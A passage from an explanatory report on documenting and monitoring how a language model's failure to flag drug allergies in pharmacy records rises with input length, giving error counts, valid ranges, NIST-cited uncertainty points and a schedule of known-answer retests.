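| Failure event | The record contains an allergy to the prescribed drug and the reply doesn't flag it |
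| Multiplier | Odds × 2.7 from 8K to 128K, 95% interval 1.6 to 4.5 |
| Wrong answers out of 500 | 20 at 8K, 24 at 16K, 30 at 32K, 40 at 64K, 50 at 128K |
| Test material | Version of the question set, source of the records, number of different records |
| Setup | Model version, tokenizer, vendor, serving software if known, full prompt, reasoning effort, temperature, reply limit |
| Valid range | 8K to 128K tokens, single-line allergies only |
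| Check outside the fit | 27 errors predicted in 300 questions at 96K, 30 observed |
| Reasons to retest | Any change in the setup, or more than 5% of inputs over 128K that reach the model |

The counts are more useful than the multiplier because a later analyst can refit the curve to them with another formula or combine them with new data.

The record should also state whether the interval describes accuracy on the fixed set of test questions or on the wider population of similar questions, a distinction NIST makes, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. Accuracy on the wider population is the one to use in a risk model, and repeating the same 500 questions twenty times barely changes its interval, though it narrows the interval for the fixed set. In tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST found that mixed models, the statistical family that includes the hierarchical fit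 for length slopes, often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

During use, the company should monitor the distribution of input lengths, server-reported token counts, the number of reasoning tokens, and the shares of refusals and cut-off replies. All of these can change before anyone notices a wrong answer.

Waiting for real errors to reveal a change in the error rate is too slow. With records over 128K going to pharmacists, the chain's model would miss about ten allergies a year, or two or three a quarter. If the error rate doubled, the chain would expect about five misses in a quarter, but it would see five or more in about 10% of quarters even if the rate hadn't changed.

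Regular tests with known answers detect changes faster. At 128K tokens, comparing two runs of 200 questions gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. Each run uses about 26 million tokens, so the chain could repeat it every month and after every announced update. Running a smaller set at 8K at the same time would show whether the whole curve had shifted or only its long end.
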